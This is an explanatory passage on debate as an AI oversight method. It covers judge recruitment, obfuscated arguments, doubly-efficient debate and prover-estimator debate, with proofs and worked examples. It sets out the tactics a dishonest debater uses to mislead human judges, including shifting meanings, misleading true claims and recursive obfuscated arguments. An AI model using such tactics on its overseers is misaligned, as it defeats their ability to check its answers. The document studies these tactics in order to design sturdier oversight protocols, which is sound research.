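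The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who read free-text exchanges. The team then tried very capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. When the team went back to recruiting judges online in 2020, it screened for careful readers who would find the physics hard. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, December 2020). A recruitment notice from August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months.

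Barnes and colleagues told judges in the 2019 debates to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled, so a claim that both accepted counted as true. They knew this assumption might be false, but reasoned that if an honest strategy beat every dishonest one more than half the time under this instruction, the best strategy would be honest, and how judges handled two liars would not matter.

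The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules in response.

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim, which decides the winner |
| Made true claims that together misled | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
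| Used a vague phrase and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater (cross-examination) |
| Returned to the same point so that the debate never ended | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Overstated a probability slightly | The score depends on how accurate each probability is |

In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater said that "its displacement increases" when the air escapes. This is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and the debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was challenged. The last change in the table addresses a flaw in simple win-or-lose judging. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 per cent, they will look better 98 times out of 100.

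The effect of penalizing a debater for choosing where the debate goes next depends on what that debater knows. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who has spotted a mistake can accept the penalty several times, because winning more than makes up for it. A liar who attacks a sound argument takes the penalty without finding a mistake, but so does an honest debater who can't tell where the mistake is.

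Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

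### What counts as an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano gave the problem its name. An obfuscated argument, in their sense, meets four conditions:

1. Its conclusion is false, and both debaters know it.
2. A small number of flawed steps make the whole argument invalid.
3. It has so many steps that checking them in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

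The best Bob can do is say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A long argument isn't necessarily obfuscated. The debate about counting primes can run to 100 rounds, and Bob will still win if he knows which half is false each time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, describes a liar who stalls by making plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. In that case Bob has the refutation and only needs a longer debate to present it. Against an obfuscated argument, extra rounds help little unless there are enough to check most of the steps.

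Obfuscated arguments also differ from ambiguous ones. Bob can see what is wrong with an ambiguous argument, and his only difficulty is getting Alice to commit to one meaning. A merely persuasive argument misleads the judge about a step, whereas with an obfuscated argument the judge may be right about every step the debate reaches and still get the answer wrong.

### A composite number with no factor anywhere

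Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. It is easy to show that the number isn't prime but extremely hard to find its factors.

The same thing works on a small scale with 8,051, which is 83 × 97. Imagine that nobody can find these two factors. If 8,051 were prime, then by a theorem of Fermat's, dividing $2^{8050}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. In fact,

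$$2^{8050}\equiv 2274 \pmod{8051},$$

so the number is composite. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings, and it does not produce a factor.

Now Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 90. Alice divides the candidates into nine intervals (2 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 89) and claims that none of them contains a factor. Eight of her nine claims are true. Both debaters can run Fermat's test, so both know that one claim is false, but neither knows which. If Bob could reliably identify the false claim, he could divide its interval repeatedly until he found the factor.

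A judge could try every candidate factor below 90. For RSA-2048, the candidates run up to about $2^{1024}$, and narrowing them down to one number takes about 1,024 halvings. If Bob guesses at each halving, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in $10^{308}$.

Alice can make this argument with almost no effort and without knowing anything about the factors, but Bob would have to factor the number to refute it. The 2018 proposal relied on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but in this case refuting the lie is far harder.

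Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. Bob has a short argument of his own, consisting of the test and the proof that it works, and he could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, while Bob's failure to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano worry more about subjects where the judge can't compare how hard the two tasks are, and they note that some incorrect mathematical proofs went unchallenged for years.

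### The odds of guessing

Suppose Alice divides her claim into $q$ subclaims, exactly one of them false, then divides each of those in the same way, for $d$ levels. There are $q^d$ claims at the bottom, and one is false. If Bob picks at random at every level, he reaches it with probability

$$\underbrace{\frac1q\times\frac1q\times\cdots\times\frac1q}_{d\text{ times}}=\frac{1}{q^d}.$$

With ten subclaims per level and three levels, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false claim by guessing. To be sure of finding it, he would have to examine all 1,000 claims, which is the work that debate was supposed to avoid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, likewise concludes that Bob can do no better than guess at random.

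A few more errors don't help Bob much. Barnes and colleagues imagine a counting debate in which both debaters can count exactly within short intervals but can only estimate the totals for longer ones. Alice overstates the total, then gives counts for the two halves that exceed the estimates by the same amount, so Bob can't tell which half to attack. If she overstates the total by eight and the estimates are good, then after 20 halvings her counts will be false for about eight of the $2^{20}$ final intervals. A random path ends at one of these with a probability of about $8/2^{20}$, or 1 in 131,072.

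These examples rely on special facts about numbers. Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false statement $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can decide and makes two claims, $A$ and $A\Rightarrow F$. In formal logic, "if $A$ then $F$" is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of her claims is false. The false claim is the implication if $A$ is true, and $A$ itself if $A$ is false.

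To defend $A$, she picks another undecided statement $B$ and claims

$$B\Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is true, both of these are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $B$. She can defend $A\Rightarrow F$ in the same way with a third statement. Each level doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

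An argument made of nested implications would look odd in a physics debate, so Alice instead picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has roughly even odds if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be strong enough to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions that Bob can't refute and that let her argue for nearly anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, including those about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

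### The judge's dilemma

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge cannot safely reject an argument for having those features. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of the honest argument for some of the same questions. One argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The honest iceberg argument had more than 20 when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. A dishonest opponent can say that either one must contain a mistake somewhere.

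Narrowing the debate to a single claim doesn't settle this, because the debaters barely disagree about any one step. In the honest arguments, their widest disagreement about a bottom-level claim was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

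A short calculation shows why the bar is so high. Suppose honest Alice gives a step 99.9 per cent, dishonest Bob gives it 96 per cent, and each scores the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. A judge who thinks the step is true with probability $p$ should favour Alice only if

$$p\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.96} > (1-p)\,\ln\frac{0.04}{0.001},$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 98.9 per cent. A layperson who is 95 per cent sure of a correct step in physics would score it for Bob.

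Checking steps at random is no better. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. If the judge checks ten random steps and finds them all correct, the probability of a flaw falls from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent. After 500 correct steps, it is still one in three.

The judge therefore needs a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. One option is to accept them, since Bob had the chance to refute them, but then Alice can win with an obfuscated argument and debate loses soundness. The other is to reject any argument that might contain a hidden flaw. This keeps out false arguments, but it also excludes many of the long, sound arguments for which people wanted debate, so completeness fails. In a 2025 exchange under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that she had always seen the problem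 as one of completeness, because a judge can keep soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

### Attempts to escape

Barnes and Christiano argue that we can't reliably identify an obfuscated argument by checking whether it matches the way anyone actually reached the conclusion, because honest arguments often don't match either. An expert may know an answer from a well-trained instinct and then have to construct a much longer case for someone who lacks it. They think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in many more answers than they could establish with the same confidence through steps a layperson can check.

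A reader of *Debate update* proposed a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, but the judge can't check that feeling by following a chain of reasoning.

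Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. This works if the arguments are short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only the claims in MA, the class of problems for which a verifier can check a polynomial-length written proof using coin tosses. MA is roughly NP with a small chance of error. The original hope was that debaters could establish the result of an exponentially large argument by exploring one path through it.

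Bob might also try to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes of his own, give the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and ask whether a certain interval contains a factor. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she wrongly says no. She can avoid this by saying she doesn't know, particularly if she can tell his number from the original. For some hard problems, Bob also can't feasibly make up a convincing example whose answer he already knows.

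*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested debates between people, suggests as a last resort that the judge decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof. The paper acknowledges that this more cautious rule gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which a failure to refute an argument counts as reliable evidence for it.

In her interview with Filan, Barnes argued that debate would need a separate method for knowledge that comes from experience. She described imitative generalisation, which searches for written rules, such as rules for recognising dog breeds, that people find plausible in advance and that fit the data. People would then apply those rules to new cases, and an AI system would learn from what they did. She said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

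Barnes and Christiano still trusted arguments in which random checking would find a flaw. An argument qualifies if it is small, or if it could be wrong only by containing many errors. For example, if the conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the final claims are false, 44 random checks would find an error about 99 per cent of the time, however long the argument is, since $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have arguments this small or this robust. The later prover-estimator protocol builds on a related idea and has Bob assign probabilities instead of locating the error.

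### The premise that fails

Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that the best play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano later argued that a dishonest debater could often cause this deliberately in ordinary language, without it looking like a trick.

The PSPACE theorem remains correct for debaters with unlimited computing power. Now give both debaters the same limited computing budget, and let the judge accept any argument that Bob can't refute. If factoring is out of reach, there is a cheap dishonest strategy $t$ that leaves the judge almost no chance of ruling for the truth:

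$$v(h,t)\approx 0 \quad\text{for every strategy } h \text{ that Bob can afford.}$$

Debaters with limited resources aren't guaranteed to have a winning honest strategy that they can compute, even when one of them is honest. Bob can be honest, know the correct answer and be as capable as Alice, and still lose. Replacing him with a selfish debater doesn't help, because a selfish debater can't switch to a winning strategy that it can't compute.

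### How often would it happen?

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common in practice is thin. Barnes and Christiano published examples of argument trees, but no rate at which judges fell for them. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told Filan in 2021 that they had not robustly shown by experiment that a liar can argue this way successfully. They had built a number of arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at it with practice. She was pessimistic herself but didn't think others should necessarily be convinced.

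*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found no significant problem with obfuscated arguments. Its debaters argued in free text and could quote evidence to the judge. When a quotation settles the point, a dishonest debater has little opportunity to build a deep tree of claims that nobody can check, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions. The paper recommends watching for obfuscated arguments on those questions.

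Researchers who design debate protocols still treat the problem as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls it the primary way a debate's outcome could differ from the outcome of examining the whole argument. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described it as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work.

Barnes gave reasons for hope in the 2025 exchange. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Most of what debaters know might have a compact argument that doesn't fail because of one mistake, but she thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, an AI system that has learned to translate a language without seeing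 any translated sentences may translate it correctly but have no compact argument that its translations are correct.

Irving agreed that the question needed more experiments. He wrote that the scalable oversight experiments since 2020, with or without debate, had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper tests, with well-trained judges who engage closely with the material and must reach the correct answer with very high reliability. Many studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, which gives a liar little opportunity to hide a flaw.

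## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest strategy with bounded computation

Obfuscated arguments work because Alice can state large claims that neither she nor Bob can check. One response is to forbid such claims by requiring Alice to spell out her argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2023 preprint published in 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that under this rule the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

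### A task made of human judgments

The theory treats the task as a program $M$ that runs for $T$ steps on a question $x$. At any step, $M$ may consult the oracle $O$ for a human judgment, a search result or a sensor reading. For a language model, $M$ can be a list of instructions in ordinary language.

The motivating example is a contract drafted by an AI. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Suppose $M$ queries a lawyer about each of 1,000 passages and outputs yes if the lawyer approves them all. Running $M$ directly would take 1,000 consultations.

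Alice claims that $M$ outputs yes, and Bob claims that it outputs no. Both may consult $O$ as often as they like, which represents the assumption that they can accurately predict what a lawyer would say, but they may misreport these predictions. When the judge consults $O$, a real lawyer answers, and only these consultations count as human effort.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a protocol doubly-efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less time and asks people few questions. The dishonest debater has no time limit. They borrowed the term from earlier work on checking outsourced computations with a single prover.

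The correct answer in this theory is whatever $M$ would output using $O$'s replies. The theory therefore guarantees that a short debate agrees with a long and careful human review, even when that review would be wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

The first protocol is the halving debate from the PSPACE proof, but Bob has far less work to do. The program now runs for only a feasible number of steps, so he can run it himself to find out which half of Alice's claim is wrong.

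For a run of a million steps, the debate takes about 20 rounds. Bob simulates fewer than two million steps in total, because each round covers half as many steps as the previous one. The judge examines about 20 memory states and checks one step, which may require asking a person one question.

The second protocol is shorter:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step of $M$.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
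3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step is a question to $O$.

In the contract example, Alice writes down the verdict she predicts a lawyer would give each passage. If she writes "approved" for passage 613 but the lawyer would reject it, Bob names that passage, and the lawyer reads only passage 613.

The honest side always wins, so $\delta=0$. If Alice's claim is true, she can write the true record, and Bob has no wrong step to name. If her claim is false, a record that ends in yes must contain a wrong step, because a correct run would end in no. Bob finds the wrong step by running $M$. Each honest debater needs time proportional to $T\log T$, and the judge needs time proportional to $\ell\log T$, where $\ell$ is the length of a question to the oracle.

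Extra computing power doesn't help Alice here, because any false record has a wrong step somewhere, and Bob can find it by redoing $T$ steps. To argue that 8,051 is prime, she can no longer make claims about whole intervals and has to write out a division for each of the 88 candidates from 2 to 89. Her division by 83 has a false remainder, which Bob finds by repeating the divisions. For RSA-2048, she would have to write about $2^{1024}$ divisions, so she can't make the argument.

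The inequality $v(h,t)\ge 1-\delta$ therefore holds for a strategy $h$ that a debater with limited computing power can carry out, and the same $h$ works against every opponent. A selfish debater who is defending the truth also has enough computing power to switch to $h$.

Irving and colleagues would let the trained system answer without a debate, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would keep the two models debating after training, without human judges. The user would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raised no objection. This protects the user only if Bob is still able and willing to object. Chen and colleagues later looked for doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover to avoid depending on a second model.

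### Cross-examination

In the second protocol, the judge reads only the part of Alice's record that Bob points to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat this as a form of cross-examination. Cross-examination also lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater.

The idea came from the physics debates at OpenAI, and Barnes and colleagues credit it to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. They wanted to stop liars from switching between two meanings of a phrase. Under their rules, a debater could ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The debater could ask perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Since nobody can copy a person, they used substitutes such as teams of two.

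Cross-examination saves the judge time because the questioning happens outside the main debate. It can also replace a text that is too long to write. Bob asks a copy of Alice what she would have written at one point, so she never has to write the rest. For debaters with unlimited computing power, Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

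The copies must not share memory. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could ask one copy of Alice about the lower half of the range and another about the upper half. If each copy knew which half he was about to attack, it could place the extra prime in the other half. Copies that can't see the later debate have to answer from a plan made in advance. Either the plan contains a false count that Bob can attack, or the copies contradict each other and Bob can quote both answers. If Alice is a language model, the debaters can create such a copy by running the model again with the earlier messages removed from its input.

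### When people disagree

The protocols so far assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but two lawyers may disagree about a passage. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of getting a yes, and the output of $M$ is random too. Alice's claim counts as true if $M$ outputs yes with probability above two thirds, and as false if that probability is below one third.

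Alice can no longer write down one correct record, so the debaters build a record together, step by step:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries.
2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. The entry is 1 if the number is at most $\hat p$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many randomly chosen people and compares the share who answer yes with $\hat p$. Alice loses if the gap reaches a set tolerance, and Bob loses if it doesn't.
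5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and states that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob thinks the true share is much lower, he stops the debate, and human raters examine that one study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find such a flaw.

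### A random draw that needs one fair debater

The second step of this protocol needs a random number that neither debater can control. If Alice chose it alone, she could always say 0.1 and make the entry 1. If Bob chose it, he could say 0.9 and make it 0 whenever $\hat p$ was lower than that. The protocol has each of them supply a number between 0 and 1, then adds the two and drops any whole part:

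$$z = (z_A + z_B) \bmod 1.$$

Suppose Bob always gives 0.3 and Alice draws her number fairly, so that every value is equally likely. Picture the numbers from 0 to 1 arranged around a circle. Adding 0.3 rotates Alice's number by three tenths of a turn, and a number that is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle stays that way after a rotation. For any fixed number $b$ from Bob,

$$\Pr[(z_A+b)\bmod 1\le \hat p]=\hat p.$$

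If $\hat p$ is 0.75, the entry is 1 with probability 0.75, whatever Bob does. The same holds with the roles reversed.

In this small part of the protocol, one honest debater is enough for the guarantee to hold exactly. That debater needs no skill, and nobody has to know which debater drew fairly. If neither does, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if Alice always says 0.4 and Bob always says 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the entry is always 1. Self-interest discourages this, because an opponent who learns a debater's predictable number can choose the result.

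Bob's number also must not depend on Alice's. If he saw that she had drawn 0.62, he could answer 0.3, which would bring the sum to 0.92 and make the entry 0. The protocol prevents this through cross-examination, where each number comes from a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the other number.

### How small errors add up

Alice and Bob can only estimate how people would answer, so Bob has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in her favour. The theorem therefore has to exclude tasks where a thousand tiny errors would completely change the result.

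It does so with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a computation's output can change when its inputs change slightly. A program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at the oracle $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$ and every question $x$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\,\max_z\left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final output changes by less than $K$ percentage points. Every program that runs for $T$ steps meets this condition with $K$ roughly proportional to $T$. But the number of questions the judge asks grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves work only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$.

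Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras contrast two statistics about a group of people answering a yes-or-no question. The average answer barely moves if each person's answer becomes slightly less certain. Whether the number of yes answers is odd, on the other hand, can change with a single answer. Take 1,000 people who are all certain to say no, and give each of them a 0.1 per cent chance of saying yes. The expected share of yes answers rises by 0.1 percentage points. The probability of an odd number of yes answers rises from zero to

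$$\frac{1-0.998^{1000}}{2}\approx 43\text{ per cent}.$$

The simplest version of the contract check suits the protocol for a fixed oracle but gains nothing from the one for a random oracle. $M$ outputs yes only if all 1,000 passages pass. If every passage is certain to pass, so is the whole contract. If each passage has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing, the probability that all of them pass is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of a yes by 63 points. $K$ must therefore be more than 600, far above $\sqrt{1000}$, which is about 32.

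A different $M$ that uses the majority answer of 25 lawyers on each passage can reduce the problem. If lawyers would in fact be unanimous about every passage, small changes in their answers rarely flip a majority, and $K$ falls to about 4. But the record then contains 25,000 predicted votes instead of 1,000.

### Twenty million answers to settle one step

The theorem describes the number of questions to people as proportional to $K^2$, which is constant if $K$ doesn't grow with the length of the task. The protocol also gives the actual numbers. It sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$, a tolerance of $1/(4d)$, and a sample of

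$$r=192\,d^2\ln 100.$$

For $K=1$, $d$ is 150 and the tolerance is $1/600$, or about 0.17 percentage points. The sample size is then

$$192\times150^2\times4.605\approx 19.9\text{ million}.$$

To settle one disputed step, the judge would have to collect almost 20 million human answers to the same question.

The proof in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows why the sample is so large. With $K=1$, honest Alice estimates each probability to within $1/1200$, and the judge's estimate is equally close to the truth with at least 98 per cent probability. Their combined error is then below the tolerance of $1/600$, so Alice wins a dispute. Bob stops the debate if his estimate differs from hers by $1/300$ or more. He will miss some of Alice's errors, but he almost certainly catches any of $1/200$ or more. Under the Lipschitz condition, the errors he misses change the final probability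 by less than $1/150$, even if Alice makes one at every step.

If Alice's claim is false, her chance of winning is then at most

$$\frac13+\frac1{150}+\frac1{25}+\frac1{50}=\frac25.$$

The first term is the chance that $M$ gives the wrong answer, the second covers the small errors that Bob misses, and the last two cover unlucky samples. If her claim is true, a similar calculation gives her at least a 63 per cent chance of winning, which the theorem rounds down to three fifths. The honest debater therefore wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.4. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the reliability to 99 per cent, but would require up to 2.6 billion answers if every debate ended in a dispute.

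These numbers come from the proof and are not a minimum. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would reduce 19.9 million to about 3.3 million without changing the protocol. With the published constants, even for $K=1$, the protocol is guaranteed to use fewer human answers than a direct run of $M$ only if the task contains more than about 20 million judgments. For the contract with 25 votes per passage and $K=4$, one dispute could take over 300 million answers, whereas the lawyers could vote on every passage with 25,000. The theorem describes how the number of human answers grows for very long tasks, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many a real debate would need.

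The debaters also need a lot of computation, because in the proof they estimate each probability by repeatedly simulating a human answer. For $K=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, this takes about 50 million simulated answers per step. A model that could state the probability accurately without sampling would not need these simulations.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a computer-checked proof of a version of the main result for random oracles. It is written in Lean 4, a programming language for proofs that software can verify. The formalization covers the protocol's correctness and counts only queries to the oracle, not other running time or memory. It uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition and different constants, and the paper advises readers to trust the constants in the Lean version.

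Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". In the code he posted, the protocol itself draws each random entry, without using numbers from the debaters. The Lean proof therefore supports the argument about estimates and disputes, but it doesn't cover the argument that one fair debater is enough to make the draw fair.

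### Claims with a checkable witness

The protocols above start from a program $M$ that can answer the question. Often nobody has such a program, but people could recognise a good solution if someone proposed one. Complexity theorists call the proposed solution a witness; the short route through 200 towns was one. In the caffeine example, a researcher might ask the AI system to devise and justify its own plan for the review, and the witness would be the plan together with its justification.

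Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras handle this by having Alice first write down a witness $w$. The debate then continues as before about whether $M$ accepts $w$. If people's answers are fixed, the debaters use the protocol in which Alice writes out the whole record. If the answers are random, they use the one with stated probabilities. The results cover NP and MA, with $M$ allowed to consult the oracle in both cases. The judge's work is the same as without a witness.

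If no valid witness exists, $M$ will reject whatever Alice writes (with high probability, if the answers are random), so Bob only has to defend that rejection and doesn't need a witness of his own. If a valid witness does exist, Alice has to know it. The theorem assumes she does and doesn't count the work of finding it, which may be the hardest part of the task.

This makes the two verdicts unequal in practice. A yes means that Alice's solution survived a competent opponent, but a no means only that the solution she offered failed. She may have missed a better one, so the judge can't conclude that there is no solution without reason to think that Alice would have found one if it existed.

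### Writing out the whole argument

Bob never has to search for a hidden flaw, because he can see Alice's full record and has enough computation to recheck it. But an honest Alice has to write that record, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a key requirement and a limitation. Their theorems apply to answers that a person could verify by reading the complete argument, given enough time.

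That argument can quickly become very long. Checking the contract passage by passage takes 1,000 judgments, but two passages may each be acceptable and still contradict each other. There are 499,500 pairs of passages and about 166 million groups of three. A lawyer would still have to look at only one disputed group, but Alice would have to predict a verdict for every group and Bob would have to check her predictions. The theorem applies because all of this takes polynomial time, but it can still require far more computation than is practical.

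Some answers may have no checkable argument of reasonable length. An AI system might recognise from patterns in a huge number of past cases that a clause will cause trouble in court, but be unable to break that knowledge into steps a lawyer could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that very capable systems may perform feasible computations for which no feasible human-checkable record exists. An honest Alice would then know the right answer but be unable to defend it under these rules. The rules keep soundness but sacrifice completeness, as does a judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated.

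The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest that this may overestimate the debaters' ability, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. If Bob misjudges what a lawyer would say about passage 613, he may leave a false entry unchallenged or challenge a true one.

Alice could shorten the record by stating large steps and expanding only the one that Bob disputes, but this is recursive debate, which brings back obfuscated arguments. The 2024 paper leaves open whether some protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring a written argument that people could check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate for this purpose in 2025.

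## Prover-estimator debate: winning without finding the flaw

When Bob faces an obfuscated argument, he knows that something is wrong but can't say where. In prover-estimator debate, he no longer has to. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to find a subclaim where Bob's probability is off, and she gains only if she is right about whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't identify such a subclaim.

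Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released the protocol as a preprint in June 2025. Its main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected theorem in July 2026.

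### A round of the debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use code review as an example. Suppose Alice has written a program with four modules. Each module has four functions, and each function has four short blocks of code. A human reviewer can judge a block but not the whole program. Alice says that the program is correct, and Bob states the probability that it is. Each round has six steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
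2. She splits the claim into subclaims. In the first round, these are that each of the four modules is correct.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If all four modules come out correct, so does the program.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
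6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After three rounds, the debate has reached a single block of code. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the human reviewer's verdict determines who gains.

Number the rounds downwards from $d$ to 0, with round 0 as the human verdict. Let $p_k$ be Bob's probability for the claim in round $k$, and let $M_k$ be 1 if the drawn answers imply that the claim is true and 0 if they imply that it is false. Let $a_k$ be 1 if Alice says "too low", $-1$ if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Her reward in round $k$ is

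$$\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(M_k-p_k).$$

The rules fix in advance a number $\rho$, which sets how delicate Alice's arguments may be and is also the factor by which the stakes grow at each step. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds, then 1 for the human verdict. Alice also receives a small opening reward of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, here 1/256, if a random answer drawn from Bob's opening probability matches her own answer to the main question.

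Until the last step, the protocol compares Bob's numbers only with his own earlier numbers. If he lies and later returns to the truth, his numbers are inconsistent and Alice gains. If he keeps lying to the end, the human's verdict shows that his numbers are wrong.

Some tasks also require Alice to supply evidence at the last step. The protocol gets this evidence by cross-examining a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate.

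### Spreading doubt over the subclaims

Suppose that Alice's program fails a test, so both debaters know it is broken. One of its 64 blocks is at fault, but neither debater can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess where to look. In prover-estimator debate, he gives the program zero probability of being correct and says that exactly one of its four modules is at fault, with each equally likely. Each module is then correct with probability 3/4. Answers drawn from these probabilities always include one faulty module, so they always imply that the program is broken, as Bob said, and Alice gains nothing in this round.

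She now has to choose a module. Bob divides his doubt again at each level, so his doubt is 1/4 about the module she chooses, 1/16 about a function in it, and 1/64 about a block in that function. With $q$ subclaims at each level, his doubt after $k$ rounds is $1/q^k$.

When the reviewer finally judges a block, Alice will probably say that Bob's 63/64 is too low. If she can't tell the blocks apart, she is right 63 times out of 64 and gains 1/64 each time. The remaining time, she has landed on the faulty block and loses 63/64. Her average gain is

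$$\frac{63}{64}\times\frac1{64}-\frac1{64}\times\frac{63}{64}=0.$$

Saying "too high" also earns her zero on average. Bob has held his own against a false claim without finding the mistake.

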